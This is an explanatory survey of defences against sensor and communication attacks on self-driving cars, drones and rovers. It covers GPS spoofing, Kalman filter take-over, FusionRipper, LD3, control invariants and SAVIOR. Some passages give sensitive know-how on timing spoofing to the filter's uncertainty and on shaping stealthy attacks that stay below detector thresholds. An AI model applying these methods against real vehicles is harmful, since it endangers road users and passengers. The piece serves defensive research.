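# Layered defence against attacks on sensing, communication and reasoning in autonomous systems

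## What layered defence means for a machine that senses, communicates and reasons

Layered defence, or defence in depth, protects a system with several mechanisms so that the failure of one does not by itself compromise the system. Armies, nuclear plants and computer networks all rely on it. In an autonomous machine such as a self-driving car, a drone or a warehouse robot, it must protect the chain of data that leads from the sensors to the machine's physical movements. An attacker who introduces false data early in that chain may not need to break into the machine's computers, because the machine's own software will pass the false data through the later stages.

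### From sensor to steering

In a car driving itself along a motorway, a satellite receiver computes the car's position at least once a second. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and inertial sensors (which measure acceleration and rotation) supply other readings. Radio messages, such as a warning that a lane has closed two kilometres ahead, arrive from other vehicles and roadside equipment. A fusion program combines all this into a single estimate of where the car is, what surrounds it and which lanes are open. A planner uses that estimate to choose a manoeuvre, a safety check tests the manoeuvre against fixed limits, and control software turns it into steering and braking. The sensors then measure the result and the loop starts again.

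*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) describes a version of this chain in which AI agents, programs that reason, remember and pursue goals, do part of the planning. One agent turns the passenger's wishes into goals, and another proposes manoeuvres. A safety check that contains no AI then tests each proposal against rules about collision distances, acceleration, road geometry and traffic law. It can approve the proposal, send it back or substitute a more cautious one. The check is predictable because it has no memory and does no reasoning. However, it examines only the manoeuvre, not the information about the world that led to it, so it can approve a detour around a road closure that does not exist if the manoeuvre itself follows the rules.

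Surveys divide autonomous systems into layers differently. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four, with cloud services and training data at the top. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues) starts with five and adds a sixth for collaboration between machines. Four system layers are enough to trace false information through a single vehicle: sensing, communication, reasoning and control.

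Each stage accepts much of the previous stage's output unchecked, mostly because engineers built it that way. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri observe in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (2025) that one model's output goes straight into the next with little human oversight or redundancy. According to Hamad and colleagues, the CAN bus, the network that links the control units inside most cars, does not authenticate senders. Later stages also have less evidence to check. A planner receives "stationary object, 40 metres ahead" without the laser returns behind that description, so it cannot re-examine them. In *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), Argo, Nardin and colleagues describe the same loss inside a satellite receiver, where the further a false signal has travelled through the processing, the less information remains to identify it. Authentication and inspection also add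 delay, which Feng and colleagues point out can itself be dangerous in a control loop.

A multi-layer attack exploits this arrangement by entering at one system layer and doing harm through another, or by entering at several at once. In one of the chains that Feng and colleagues trace, an attacker fires laser pulses at a lidar (sensing), the perception software reports an obstacle that is not there (reasoning), and the car brakes hard on an open road (control). In another, an intruder joins the robot's internal message system and publishes a false speed command, which bypasses the planner. In the first chain, every component after the lidar works as designed, but the system is running on what the survey calls a "coherent but false state". Testing any component in isolation would find nothing wrong.

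### How a receiver accepts a false position

GPS spoofing, the sending of false satellite signals that a receiver takes for real ones, is the standard example of a falsehood that enters at the first stage. (GNSS is the general name for GPS and its counterparts.) Each satellite broadcasts a known code, and the receiver shifts a stored copy in time until it matches the signal from the antenna. The delay gives the distance to that satellite, and distances to at least four satellites are enough to calculate the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error. The receiver does not check who sent the code. Real signals arrive weaker than the receiver's background noise, and, as *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) notes, civilian signals follow a public format and usually carry no authentication. A nearby transmitter can therefore send the same codes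 with different delays, and the receiver will find a match. If the false signal is strong enough, or if jamming has first interrupted the receiver's tracking of the satellites, the receiver can lock on to it. While the receiver tracks a mixture of real and false signals, its position may wander or vanish. Once it tracks only false ones, Argo and colleagues write, it settles on a "controlled but internally consistent false state". Because the distances agree with one another, the receiver reports a position as usual, and the car's navigation software places the car in the next lane or the next town without any sign of a fault.

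### Defence in depth

Layered defence is a term from military strategy. A commander who defends in depth prepares further positions behind the front line, so that attackers who break through lose momentum while reserves prepare a counter-attack. At Kursk in 1943 the Red Army built several such lines. The German offensive never got through all of them, and the Soviet counter-offensives pushed the front hundreds of miles west.

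Nuclear engineers adopted layered defence as a series of barriers and procedures between radioactive material and people. American fire rules for nuclear plants, for example, have three goals: preventing fires, detecting and extinguishing those that start anyway, and making sure that the reactor can still shut down safely. The US National Security Agency brought the concept into computing, where it usually means placing several independent controls in an intruder's path, such as a firewall and antivirus software on the machine behind it. The computing version emphasises the number of barriers, whereas much of the value of the military and nuclear versions lies in what happens after a barrier fails. A moving vehicle is closer to the military and nuclear cases.

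The sequence in the fire rules also applies to vehicles, with one addition. Prevention keeps false information out, through measures such as shielding a sensor or signing messages. Detection establishes that false information has got in. Containment limits what it can do, for instance by having the car ignore the suspect receiver or having a filter cap the car's speed. Recovery restores a true estimate or switches to a simpler fallback mode that does not need the corrupted input.

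Adding layers does not always make a system safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents*, argued that redundant safety devices make a system more complex, which opens it to new errors, and that they can tempt people to run it faster. Hamad and colleagues add that security measures at different layers will not be effective unless designers make them work together.

### The four checks

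Eslami and Yu recommend four kinds of check for attacks that cross layers and claim that together they offer robustness that no single mechanism can.

An invariant is a relation that must hold if the data are true. For example, if the wheel sensors show a speed of 30 metres per second, the satellite position should change by about 30 metres in one second. If the reported position changes by 33 metres, the residual, which is the reported value minus the predicted one, is 3 metres. The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual *r* exceeds a limit.

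Drift detection adds up residuals over time. A common form keeps a running sum, Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − b), where *b* is an allowance for ordinary noise, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. Suppose the limit is 5 metres for a single reading and 10 metres for the sum, the allowance is 1 metre, and there is no noise. An attacker who shifts the position by an extra 1.5 metres every second stays under the single-reading limit, but the sum grows by half a metre a second and raises an alarm after 21 seconds, when the position is about 31 metres wrong. An attacker who shifts it by only 0.9 metres a second sets off neither alarm, and after one minute the error is 54 metres.

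A provenance check tests where the data came from and whether anyone altered or replayed them, usually by cryptography, without judging the content itself. Cross-source validation compares one source with another that the attacker is not assumed to control. The four categories overlap. For example, the invariant above uses wheel speed, so it also compares two sources.

| Check | What it compares | What must be true for it to work | What it cannot see |
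|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | A reported value with the value that a physical law or fixed relation predicts | The model is accurate, and the attacker does not control every quantity in it | A false value that obeys the relation, or an error smaller than the allowance for noise |
| Drift detection | The accumulated sum of small residuals with a limit | Residuals stay within the noise allowance when nobody is attacking, and the starting point was true | A change slower than the allowance, or harm done before the sum reaches the limit |
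| Provenance check | A signature, identity or time stamp with trusted keys and clocks | Keys are secret, the equipment supports the check, and the legitimate sender is honest | False content from a valid sender, a sensor deceived before signing, some relayed signals |
| Cross-source validation | Two or more sources that describe the same thing | A second source exists, and the attacker has not reached it | A falsehood common to all the sources; with only two, which one is wrong |

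Provenance checks can accept a genuine signal that an attacker has relayed or replayed. This is the blind spot people most often overlook, because a valid signature looks like proof. Modern cars, for example, unlock when the key fob is near. Thieves can relay the radio exchange between a car and a distant fob without reading or altering it, so even strong cryptography will confirm a genuine key that is several hundred metres away. Satellite signals have the same weakness. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) reports that the vast majority of receivers do not yet support authentication, and that an attacker could record and replay authenticated signals anyway. A receiver with an accurate clock may detect a replay, because the signal arrives late and causes a jump in time. But *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with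 Opportunistic Data* also describes a variant that delays satellites individually, which shifts the position without changing the time.

Cross-source validation assumes that some of the sensors are uncompromised, as Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state in *SoK*, a systematic study of sensor weaknesses. This is often reasonable. For example, sound at the right pitch can disturb an inertial sensor, but different models usually resonate at different pitches, so a single tone is unlikely to disturb two of them. But electrical interference that enters through shared wiring can reach every redundant sensor at once. Sometimes there is no second source to check against, as when only one other vehicle warns a car of a hazard around a blind corner.

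### Errors, and attackers who plan around them

Every check sometimes raises an alarm when nobody is attacking and sometimes misses a real attack. The frequency of the first mistake is called the false-alarm rate. For a given check, a tighter limit reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms in a machine that measures continuously. A check that runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in ten thousand readings does so about every 17 minutes. A car that pulled over each time would be impractical, so designers loosen the limit, which also lets an attacker do more without raising an alarm.

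How much that matters depends on who is attacking. When someone broadcasts false satellite signals over a wide area, a receiver not specifically targeted typically shows a sudden jump in position or time. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) calls such a jump trivial to detect, although many older receivers cannot run even the basic test. A stealthy attack, like the 0.9 metres a second above, stays below the detector's threshold. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes the attack to fit it, perhaps by moving slowly to evade one check and copying valid signals to evade another.

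Security also differs here from ordinary reliability engineering, because an attacker can study a detector's threshold and adapt to it. Feng and colleagues note that fog, glare or a sensor out of calibration can send an error down the same path from sensing to braking. A good check should catch these errors too. But a detector that performs well against random faults, or against a fixed set of recorded attacks, has not yet been tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

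### From alarm to response

Argo and colleagues grade defences against spoofing by whether they detect that some signals are false, identify which ones, or restore a solution based only on real ones. A receiver that can only detect spoofing can stop reporting a false position, but it then has no position to report. That is a nuisance on a phone, but a car at motorway speed needs some other way to stay in its lane. If it has none, an attacker who only wants to stop the car can do so by setting off the detector.

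Feng and colleagues say a system should raise an alarm and also keep the abnormality from turning into movement. One established design pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simpler, verified one, and a monitor switches to the second when the first is about to break a safety limit. In their survey, Feng and colleagues propose judging hardware defences by false-alarm rates, the delay before intervention, violations of safety limits and the success of recovery, as well as by how many attacks they detect. They also warn that in simulations, where a researcher can reset the scene after a crash, counting a reset as a recovery makes the defence look better than it is.

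A published detection rate is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone would have been hurt. For each case below, the question is whether adding a check reduced the harm or only added an alarm.

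## GPS spoofing against a self-driving car that combines several sensors

When satellite signals are spoofed, a self-driving taxi has more ways to locate itself than a phone does. Its lidar matches laser scans of the surroundings against a stored map, and its inertial sensors track the car's motion between position readings. As security researchers long expected, the true readings usually outweigh the false one and defeat the spoofing in practice, but in some cases the position error was still large enough to put a car off the road.

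In driverless cars, perception software usually detects only obstacles, and localization software alone estimates the car's position in its lane. The control software continually steers to keep that estimated position at the lane's centre. If the estimate is half a metre too far to the right, the car ends up half a metre left of centre while the software registers it as centred.

### How a Kalman filter merges the readings

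Most of these cars merge their sensor data with a Kalman filter, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls a workhorse of sensor fusion. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found the filter used in 14 of 18 localization papers from the leading robotics conferences of 2018 and 2019.

The filter keeps two running figures, a best estimate of the position and a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. It alternates between two steps. In the prediction step it moves the estimate forward using the inertial sensors' acceleration and rotation, and normally raises the variance, because those measurements are imperfect. In the update step it takes in a position reading from GPS or lidar. In one dimension, with a predicted position *x* of variance *P* and a reading *z* of variance *R*, the update is:

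K = P / (P + R)

new x = x + K(z − x)

new P = (1 − K)P

*K*, the Kalman gain, is the fraction of the difference between the reading and the prediction that the filter adds to its estimate. A reading changes the estimate more when the reading is precise (small *R*) or the filter's prediction is uncertain (large *P*). Real filters do the same calculation with matrices so that they can also track velocity and orientation.

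An outlier test guards the update. The usual one is the chi-squared test, which divides the square of the residual by the uncertainty that the filter expects in it:

χ² = (z − x)² / (P + R)

If the result exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841, the filter discards the reading or uses only part of it. When the variances are correct, about one in twenty unspoofed readings gives a result above 3.841. This is a residual check like those in the previous section, except that its limit in metres widens as the filter's estimated uncertainty grows.

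Suppose the car is at 0 and the filter predicts 0, but a spoofer makes the GPS receiver report 1 metre, with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 centimetres). This example leaves out the uncertainty that each prediction step would add.

| Situation | Variance of the estimate beforehand | Reading | Test value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident filter, false GPS | 0.01 | 1 m | 50 | Rejected |
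| Uncertain filter, false GPS | 0.30 | 1 m | 3.23 | Accepted; the estimate moves 0.97 m |
| Same uncertain filter a moment later, honest lidar | 0.0097 | 0 m | About 48 | Rejected |

The confident filter easily rejects the false reading. The uncertain one, with a standard deviation of 55 centimetres, accepts it, and its position estimate moves almost the whole metre. Accepting such a precise reading also cuts its variance to 0.0097, as low as the first filter's, even though its estimate is now wrong. As the last row shows, the test then rejects the correct lidar reading of 0.

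The result depends heavily on which reading arrives first. If the correct lidar reading had reached the uncertain filter before the false GPS reading, the variance would have fallen to 0.0097 around the true position, and the GPS reading would have scored about 51. Frequent readings from a good lidar therefore protect the filter, and the danger comes when the lidar readings are also uncertain.

### What spoofing did to Baidu Apollo

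Shen, Won and colleagues studied the filter in Apollo, the software behind Baidu's self-driving taxis in China. The filter had the best published accuracy in their survey, about 5 centimetres. It received GPS readings once a second, lidar positions five times a second and inertial readings 200 times a second.

To set an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, the researchers first searched exhaustively for the most damaging false GPS positions in each ten-second window of a four-minute drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California. Even so, 71% of these attacks moved the car's estimate of its position by less than 50 centimetres. An attack would need to move it by about 90 centimetres to make the car leave a local road, and by about 2.4 metres to make it reach the oncoming lane. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than 8 centimetres. The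 outlier test limited the first false reading's effect to a few centimetres, and five lidar readings corrected that error before the next GPS reading arrived.

In 14% of the windows from the real drive, however, the error passed 2 metres. It grew exponentially, much as it would if GPS were the only source of position. The logs showed that this happened because the filter had started to reject the lidar as an outlier. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It was associated with high initial uncertainty in the filter and high uncertainty reported by the lidar, as in the worked example.

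An attacker in a following car cannot read the filter's variance but can watch how the victim's car moves in its lane. FusionRipper, which builds on this observation, waits for signs that the filter is uncertain and only then spoofs GPS aggressively. On six recorded drives, with up to two minutes per attempt and the best attack settings for each recording, it succeeded in at least 97% of trials at putting the car off the road and in at least 91.3% at putting it into the oncoming lane. With settings worked out in advance, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%. The trials fed recorded sensor data with false GPS positions into the real localization software, so they measure errors in the position estimate rather than crashes.

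The team told 29 companies before publishing. According to its account in Synced (2021), 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix. In the same account, the team suggested a stopgap in which the car uses its cameras' view of the lane markings to detect the attack, then stops.

### Combining sources is different from validating them

During the take-over effect, the filter works as its designers intended, though the result can look like bad tuning. It computes the best single estimate on the assumption that each source's errors are random and its reported uncertainty is accurate. A spoofer breaks that assumption by supplying a false position that appears precise, and the better the filter combines the sources, the more efficiently it spreads the error.

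The chi-squared test compares each new reading with an estimate that earlier readings have already shaped, so it does not validate the new reading independently. Once an attacker has shifted the estimate, the test can accept false readings and reject correct ones. A useful cross-check needs a reference kept separate from the fused estimate, so that false readings cannot shift the reference too.

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) develops the stopgap into such a defence, called LD3. LD3 uses lane detection as its reference. This is software that finds the painted lines in a camera image and measures how far the car is from the middle of its lane. Ordinary cars already use it for lane-keeping, but driverless cars had mostly left it out of localization because it gives a position within the lane but not on the map.

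That made lidar a candidate for an independent source, but lidar also registers painted lines, which reflect more brightly than asphalt. If lidar positioning relied on those lines, the check would not be fully independent. The team therefore erased the lane lines from recorded laser data, and in a second version shifted them by half a lane. Apollo's lidar positions were off by 6.4 centimetres with the original lines, 6.5 without them and 6.3 with the shifted ones. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the error did not change, because its lidar software ignores brightness. Lidar positioning in both systems apparently relies on buildings and roadside shapes instead.

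Another approach is to predict the car's position from its steering and acceleration, as invariant-based defences for drones and rovers do. The team adapted one of these, SAVIOR, and found it only slightly better than random guessing. Its motion model was off by about a metre after one second on a winding local road, and an error of less than half a metre can take a car out of a narrow lane. Attackers try to push drones off course by perhaps 50 metres, so a crude model is good enough for drones.

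### How LD3 detects an attack and stops the car

About 20 times a second, LD3 makes two estimates of the car's distance from the lane's centre, one from the fused position and a map and the other from the camera. It tracks the difference between them with the same running sum as the drift detector described earlier, using an allowance of 0.6 metres and an alarm limit of 0.1 metres. Without an attack, the two estimates never differed by as much as 0.6 metres. The alarm limit is so low that the sum can hardly build up before the alarm is triggered, so LD3 behaves much like a check on single readings with a threshold of 0.7 metres. This makes it quick, but it loses most of the advantage of drift detection against a patient attacker.

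The team checked the fused position instead of the raw GPS reading, because the raw reading is noisy enough in normal driving to cause false alarms. This also means the check does not depend on which input was false.

After an alarm the car brakes to a stop in its own lane, because it cannot pull over reliably without knowing its position. Stopping from 60 miles an hour takes more than 50 metres, and the car still needs something to steer by while it slows. LD3 uses both the fused position and the camera rather than the camera alone, because the camera might be the source under attack. It runs a small Kalman filter on the two distances and replaces part of each source's reported uncertainty with a penalty for how far that source has recently strayed from the lane's centre. The source that has strayed further loses influence. If the recent deviations add up to 4 metres for the fused position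 and 1 metre for the camera, for example, the filter divides each by their geometric mean, 2, and gets penalties of 2 and 0.5.

The main test used 562 attack runs, 344 on local roads and 218 on highways, based on four recorded drives from a South Korean dataset. Without a defence, the FusionRipper attack succeeded in over 98% of runs. LD3 detected every attack at an average error below half a metre, with no false alarms. In four highway runs the car would have crossed a lane line while braking, but it always came to rest inside its lane.

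The comparison with a plainer response matters more than the perfect detection score. The team also tried braking at the first alarm while still steering by the fused position. On one highway drive, more than 75% of the attacks still reached their goal, although the detector had caught every one. Tests in a driving simulator showed the same gap, with ten runs for each combination of road and defence:

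| Simulated road | No defence | Detection and plain braking | Full LD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, low speed | 7.94 m, fell off the road | 1.69 m, stopped across the lane line | 0.47 m, stopped in lane |
| Straight road, high speed | 7.93 m, fell off the road | 1.64 m, stopped across the lane line | 0.69 m, stopped in lane |
| San Francisco, straight street | 1.84 m, hit a tree or barrier | 1.02 m, hit the kerb | 0.67 m, stopped in lane |
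| San Francisco, curved street | 0.97 m, hit the lane divider | 0.90 m, hit the lane divider | 0.43 m, stopped in lane |

The distances are average maximum deviations from the lane's centre. On the curved street, detecting the attack and just braking reduced the deviation by 7 centimetres, and the car still hit the divider. The second source was useful because the car could steer by it after the alarm.

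The researchers also ran a limited physical test, in which a car-sized vehicle drove along a marked lane in a car park at 2 and 4 metres a second. They added the false deviation directly to its position software. With LD3, the vehicle stopped near the centre of the lane. Without LD3, it strayed more than 2 metres, and they had to press the emergency button. Autoware's lane detector could not produce distances in metres, so they took the lane position from the map and the unaltered localization output. The test therefore confirms that the braking and steering work on a real vehicle, but it does not test the camera.

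The team reported no false alarms on its four drives, but it had chosen the allowance and the limit using those same drives. A separate night drive of about 25 kilometres, cut into 98 segments, also produced no false alarms. On its own, that result is still compatible with a true rate of around 3% per segment, or one needless emergency stop about every eight kilometres. A taxi company would need a rate thousands of times lower.

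### Attackers who know about the lane check

LD3 needs lane markings, so it switches itself off where there are none, as at most junctions. Shen, Luo and colleagues argue that this weakens the defence very little. Of 1,813 attack starts in the recordings, only 15, or 0.8%, reached their goal on a stretch without markings. An attacker using FusionRipper has to wait for moments when the car's position estimate is uncertain, and cannot arrange for one to fall at a junction.

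That argument has weakened. In *The Ghost Navigator*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the filter's vulnerability also depends on how the car is moving, which the 2020 study had considered unimportant. Pulling away from a standstill, accelerating out of a turn and cruising fast all made take-over more likely. Timing attacks to the car's motion raised the success rate from FusionRipper's 59.5% to 82% for off-road attacks and from 45.5% to 73.5% for wrong-way attacks. An attacker can anticipate these movements, or provoke them by driving in front of the victim. Cars stop, turn and pull away mostly at junctions, where the lane check is off. The 0.8% figure comes from attacks that were not timed this way, so it may well be too low for timed attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that Apollo used this type of filter from version 2.0 through version 10.0, so the finding is not limited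 to obsolete software.

An attacker can also stay below LD3's alarm limit. Shen and colleagues calculated the worst case, in which the attacker knows LD3's settings, controls the fused position precisely and knows where the lane detector will err. With no error in lane detection, the attacker can push the car 0.7 metres off centre without an alarm. With an average error, the largest deviation across the four drives was 0.99 metres. With a rare large error, it was 1.29 metres, just under the 1.3 metres that the team counted as a successful attack on a local road.

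The margin is wider than one centimetre, because the 1.29 metres came from a highway drive, where the attacker's goal was 1.9 metres. The worst figure on local roads was 1.14 metres. A more serious problem is that the goal depends on the width of the road. The 2020 study assumed narrow urban lanes, where about 0.9 metres was enough to put a car off a local road. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) cites an analysis in which errors of 0.29 metres on general roads, or 0.74 metres on highways, may take a car out of its lane. By that measure, an attacker could cause a lane departure on an ordinary road without triggering LD3. The defence usefully limits the error, but the limit is too high for narrow roads.

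LD3 also checks only sideways position. A false reading that places the car 20 metres further along the same lane leaves both distances from the centre unchanged, though it could make the car turn too early or miss an exit. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns more generally that a false route can evade filters that compare sensors numerically if it fits both the car's real motion and the road network. Antennas that measure the direction of each signal could help, but many vehicles lack them. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes a detector that uses a clustering method to find attacks split into small steps. Its example is a 10-metre shift made in ten one-metre steps, each large enough to take many cars out of their lane.

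### Could someone attack both sources at once?

LD3's detector assumes that nobody attacks localization and lane detection at the same time, as Shen, Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They did test an attack on lane detection alone, using the effects of a deceptive patch on the road surface. The attack did not affect steering until it set off the alarm, because the car normally steers by the fused position. After the alarm, the penalty reduced the camera's influence, and the car strayed 8 centimetres on average before stopping. An attacker can therefore force the car to stop by attacking either localization or lane detection.

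A combined attack is much harder because, to avoid an alarm, the false lane position has to stay within about 0.6 metres of the false map position while the car moves. In 2023 the team thought this impractical because nobody had shown it, and because the realistic attacks on lane detection relied on patterns fixed to the ground, which an attacker would have to place before knowing where the filter would become uncertain.

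The second reason no longer holds well. *The Ghost Navigator* makes the moment more predictable, and the false lane lines need not stay in one place. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists attacks that project phantom lanes from drones or digital billboards. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports an attack triggered by traffic cones, which anyone can move. It worked in 57 of 100 images taken on closed roads. However, the attacker must have corrupted the lane detector's training data beforehand, and success in 57% of single images is far from the continuous agreement that a combined attack needs.

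The lidar, which gave correct readings in the worked example, can also be attacked. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes laser attacks that caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three popular lidar localization programs during tests on real vehicles. *D-SLAMSpoof* needs only one device beside the road and no access to the car's software. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) also causes errors in lidar localization without touching the sensor. In principle, LD3 covers these cases because it compares the camera with the fused position, whichever input corrupted that position. However, its published tests of localization attacks used only GPS spoofing.

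The other reason was that nobody had demonstrated a combined attack, but if few people have tried, that is only weak evidence that such an attack is difficult. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that fuses sensors. It lists coordinated attacks on several sensors among the threats that remain under-explored.

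*GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also compares camera-based lane detection with a precise map to detect GPS spoofing and correct for it. LaneGuard, by Sato, Wang and colleagues, reverses the check, using rough localization and public maps to detect attacks on lane detection. LD3 relies on correct camera data to catch false positions, while LaneGuard relies on correct localization to catch false lane lines. Installing both in one car would give no added protection against the combined attack, because they compare the same two sources.

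## Physical checks and slow attacks on drones and rovers

A small drone or rover rarely carries the lidar and detailed map that help protect a self-driving taxi. It does have a record of every command its controller has issued, and physics limits how the vehicle can respond. Since 2018, researchers have used that record and those limits to check sensor readings. The checks catch crude attacks within a fraction of a second, but they have to tolerate wind, sensor noise and prediction errors. Attacks that stayed within that tolerance pushed real drones as much as 15 metres off course on 50-metre flights.

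### Building an invariant from a vehicle's motion

Akowuah and Kong give a simple example of an invariant based on physical laws in *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). If a car is on a slope with its brakes off, gravity pulls it downhill, so a satellite receiver that reports it as stationary must be wrong.

A working check needs numbers. Suppose a rover is moving at 2 metres per second and its controller commands an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the rover should be moving at 2.05 metres per second and be about 0.2 metres further on. If the speed sensor reports 2.35 instead, the residual is 0.30 metres per second. The general form of this calculation is:

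next state = A × state + B × command

predicted reading = C × state + D × command

The state is a list of quantities such as position, speed and tilt, and the matrices *A* to *D* describe how one vehicle responds. Engineers find the matrices by system identification. They run the vehicle on varied missions, record the commands and readings, and use software to find the coefficients that fit best. Akowuah and Kong call this a grey-box approach, because the engineers already know the form of the equations. In a black-box approach, a machine-learning model learns the form as well. An invariant can also be a conservation rule, like the one used to check queues in the drone swarm described later.

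### Control invariants

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, modelled the vehicle and its control software together and called this model a control invariant. It takes the controller's target, such as a 30-degree turn, and predicts the angle the vehicle should reach. To avoid detection, an attacker who spoofs a gyroscope therefore has to imitate both the vehicle's physics and its response to a target that the attacker cannot see. The team added the check to the main control loop of eleven set-ups, which covered quadcopters, a six-rotor drone and rovers. Four of the vehicles were real and the rest were simulated. About five missions provided enough data to fit the model.

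The check adds up errors over a window of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the vehicle. Because the model is simpler than the real controller, it may finish a turn slightly later than the vehicle. The team set the window to the longest such lag and the threshold to the largest error seen in attack-free training runs. For the roll angle of one quadcopter, the threshold was 91. The paper gives the unit as degrees, but the published algorithm averages squared errors, so a steady error of about 9.5 degrees would reach the threshold.

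Each vehicle then ran 20 new missions without an attack, and the check raised no false alarms. In 20 further missions per vehicle, it detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. GPS spoofing of a rover took longer to detect, at 0.6 seconds, and a corrupted control setting took 1.1 seconds because its effect on the quadcopter's flight built up gradually. The check slowed the control program by less than 2.3%.

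However, these attacks were blunt, and the team simulated them in software. In a test of different attack strengths, even the mildest random attack replaced the roll angle with a value anywhere between −36 and +36 degrees. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could in theory imitate the vehicle closely enough to keep the errors small, but they expected this to be difficult for someone who can only influence a sensor indirectly, for example with sound.

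An attacker can also exploit the end of each window, when the check clears the accumulated error and restarts its model from the vehicle's reported state. Without the restart, the model's own errors would build up until they caused a false alarm. But if the reported state is slightly false, the model starts the next window from that false state.

### Adding up errors without a window

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaced the window with a cumulative-sum test. This is the running sum described earlier for drift detection, and it grows whenever a residual exceeds the allowance for noise. No timer resets the sum, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading an attack across two windows.

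Suppose the test monitors a rover's speed ten times a second, with an allowance of 0.05 metres per second, a threshold of 0.5 and no noise. An attacker adds a constant 0.30 metres per second to the speed reading. The sum rises to 0.25, then 0.50, then 0.75, and the alarm sounds at the third sample, because 0.50 equals the threshold without exceeding it. Smaller biases give very different results:

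| Constant false speed | Growth of the sum per sample | Alarm | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m/s | 0.25 | Third sample (0.3 seconds) | 0.09 m at the alarm |
| 0.06 m/s | 0.01 | 51st sample (5.1 seconds) | 0.31 m at the alarm |
| 0.05 m/s | 0 | Never | 3 m after one minute, and still growing |

The last row assumes that nothing else measures the rover's position. Detecting this attack would require a smaller allowance. A higher sampling rate or a lower threshold would not help, because the sum would still stay at zero. But the allowance has to be larger than the average size of the residuals in normal driving, or the sum will climb when nobody is attacking. The size of the undetected region therefore depends mainly on how accurately the model predicts the vehicle's behaviour.

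An attacker who knows the prediction and the settings can do slightly better than a constant bias. Quinonez and colleagues derived the optimal attack, which starts with one jump equal to the threshold plus the allowance, here 0.55 metres per second. This brings the sum exactly to the threshold, and a residual of 0.05 at every later sample keeps it there.

### What SAVIOR gained from a better model

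To make its predictions more accurate, SAVIOR uses the standard equations of motion, twelve for a quadcopter, instead of a linear approximation. The linear approximation is less accurate because the rotors push along the drone's own axis, so its sideways acceleration depends on the sines and cosines of its tilt. System identification only has to find a few physical constants, such as the drone's mass and the thrust of its rotors. An extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations, then predicts each reading.

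The team installed SAVIOR on an Intel drone and a model car. It detected GPS spoofing of the drone after 0.2 seconds, and a half-metre error in the car's view of its lane after 0.1 seconds. It used about 5% of the drone's processor time and 2% of the car's. In a comparison on the drone, SAVIOR caught nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%, while the team's version of Choi's detector had a false-alarm rate of about 40% when its threshold was low enough to catch nearly all attacks.

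That 40% seems to conflict with the earlier result of no false alarms. The two results probably differ because Choi and colleagues tested large disturbances, which a loose threshold can catch, whereas this comparison included small gyroscope biases. The SAVIOR team also used a fixed three-second window, while the original method fits the window to each vehicle, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older design.

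The tests against optimal stealthy attacks are more informative. These attacks are designed never to raise an alarm, so the team measured how far each detector let the drone stray instead of how often it detected the attack. In a 20-second attack on the altitude reading, the drone with the older detector crashed without an alarm. With SAVIOR, the drone's altitude changed slowly and returned to normal once the attack ended. SAVIOR did not detect the attack either, but with its better model, an attack small enough to avoid an alarm could not do serious damage within 20 seconds.

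A tighter check is also more sensitive to weather. In simulation, gusts of wind made SAVIOR raise false alarms because its equations assumed still air. Adding a wind sensor to the simulated drone removed the false alarms, but the real drone flew only when there was no significant wind. Choi's detector had shown only small errors in simulated winds of up to 25 metres per second, though with a different gust model. A looser detector tolerates storms partly because it allows larger errors, which an attacker can also exploit. As the previous section described, even SAVIOR's kind of model was too crude for cars.

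### How much harm stayed below the threshold

In *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020), Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman measured how much damage an attacker could do without setting off two window-based detectors. One was Choi's control invariants, and the other compared readings with the predictions of an extended Kalman filter. They had introduced the attacks in *Out of Control* (2019) on simulators and two real vehicles. The 2020 paper extended them to eight vehicles, three of them real.

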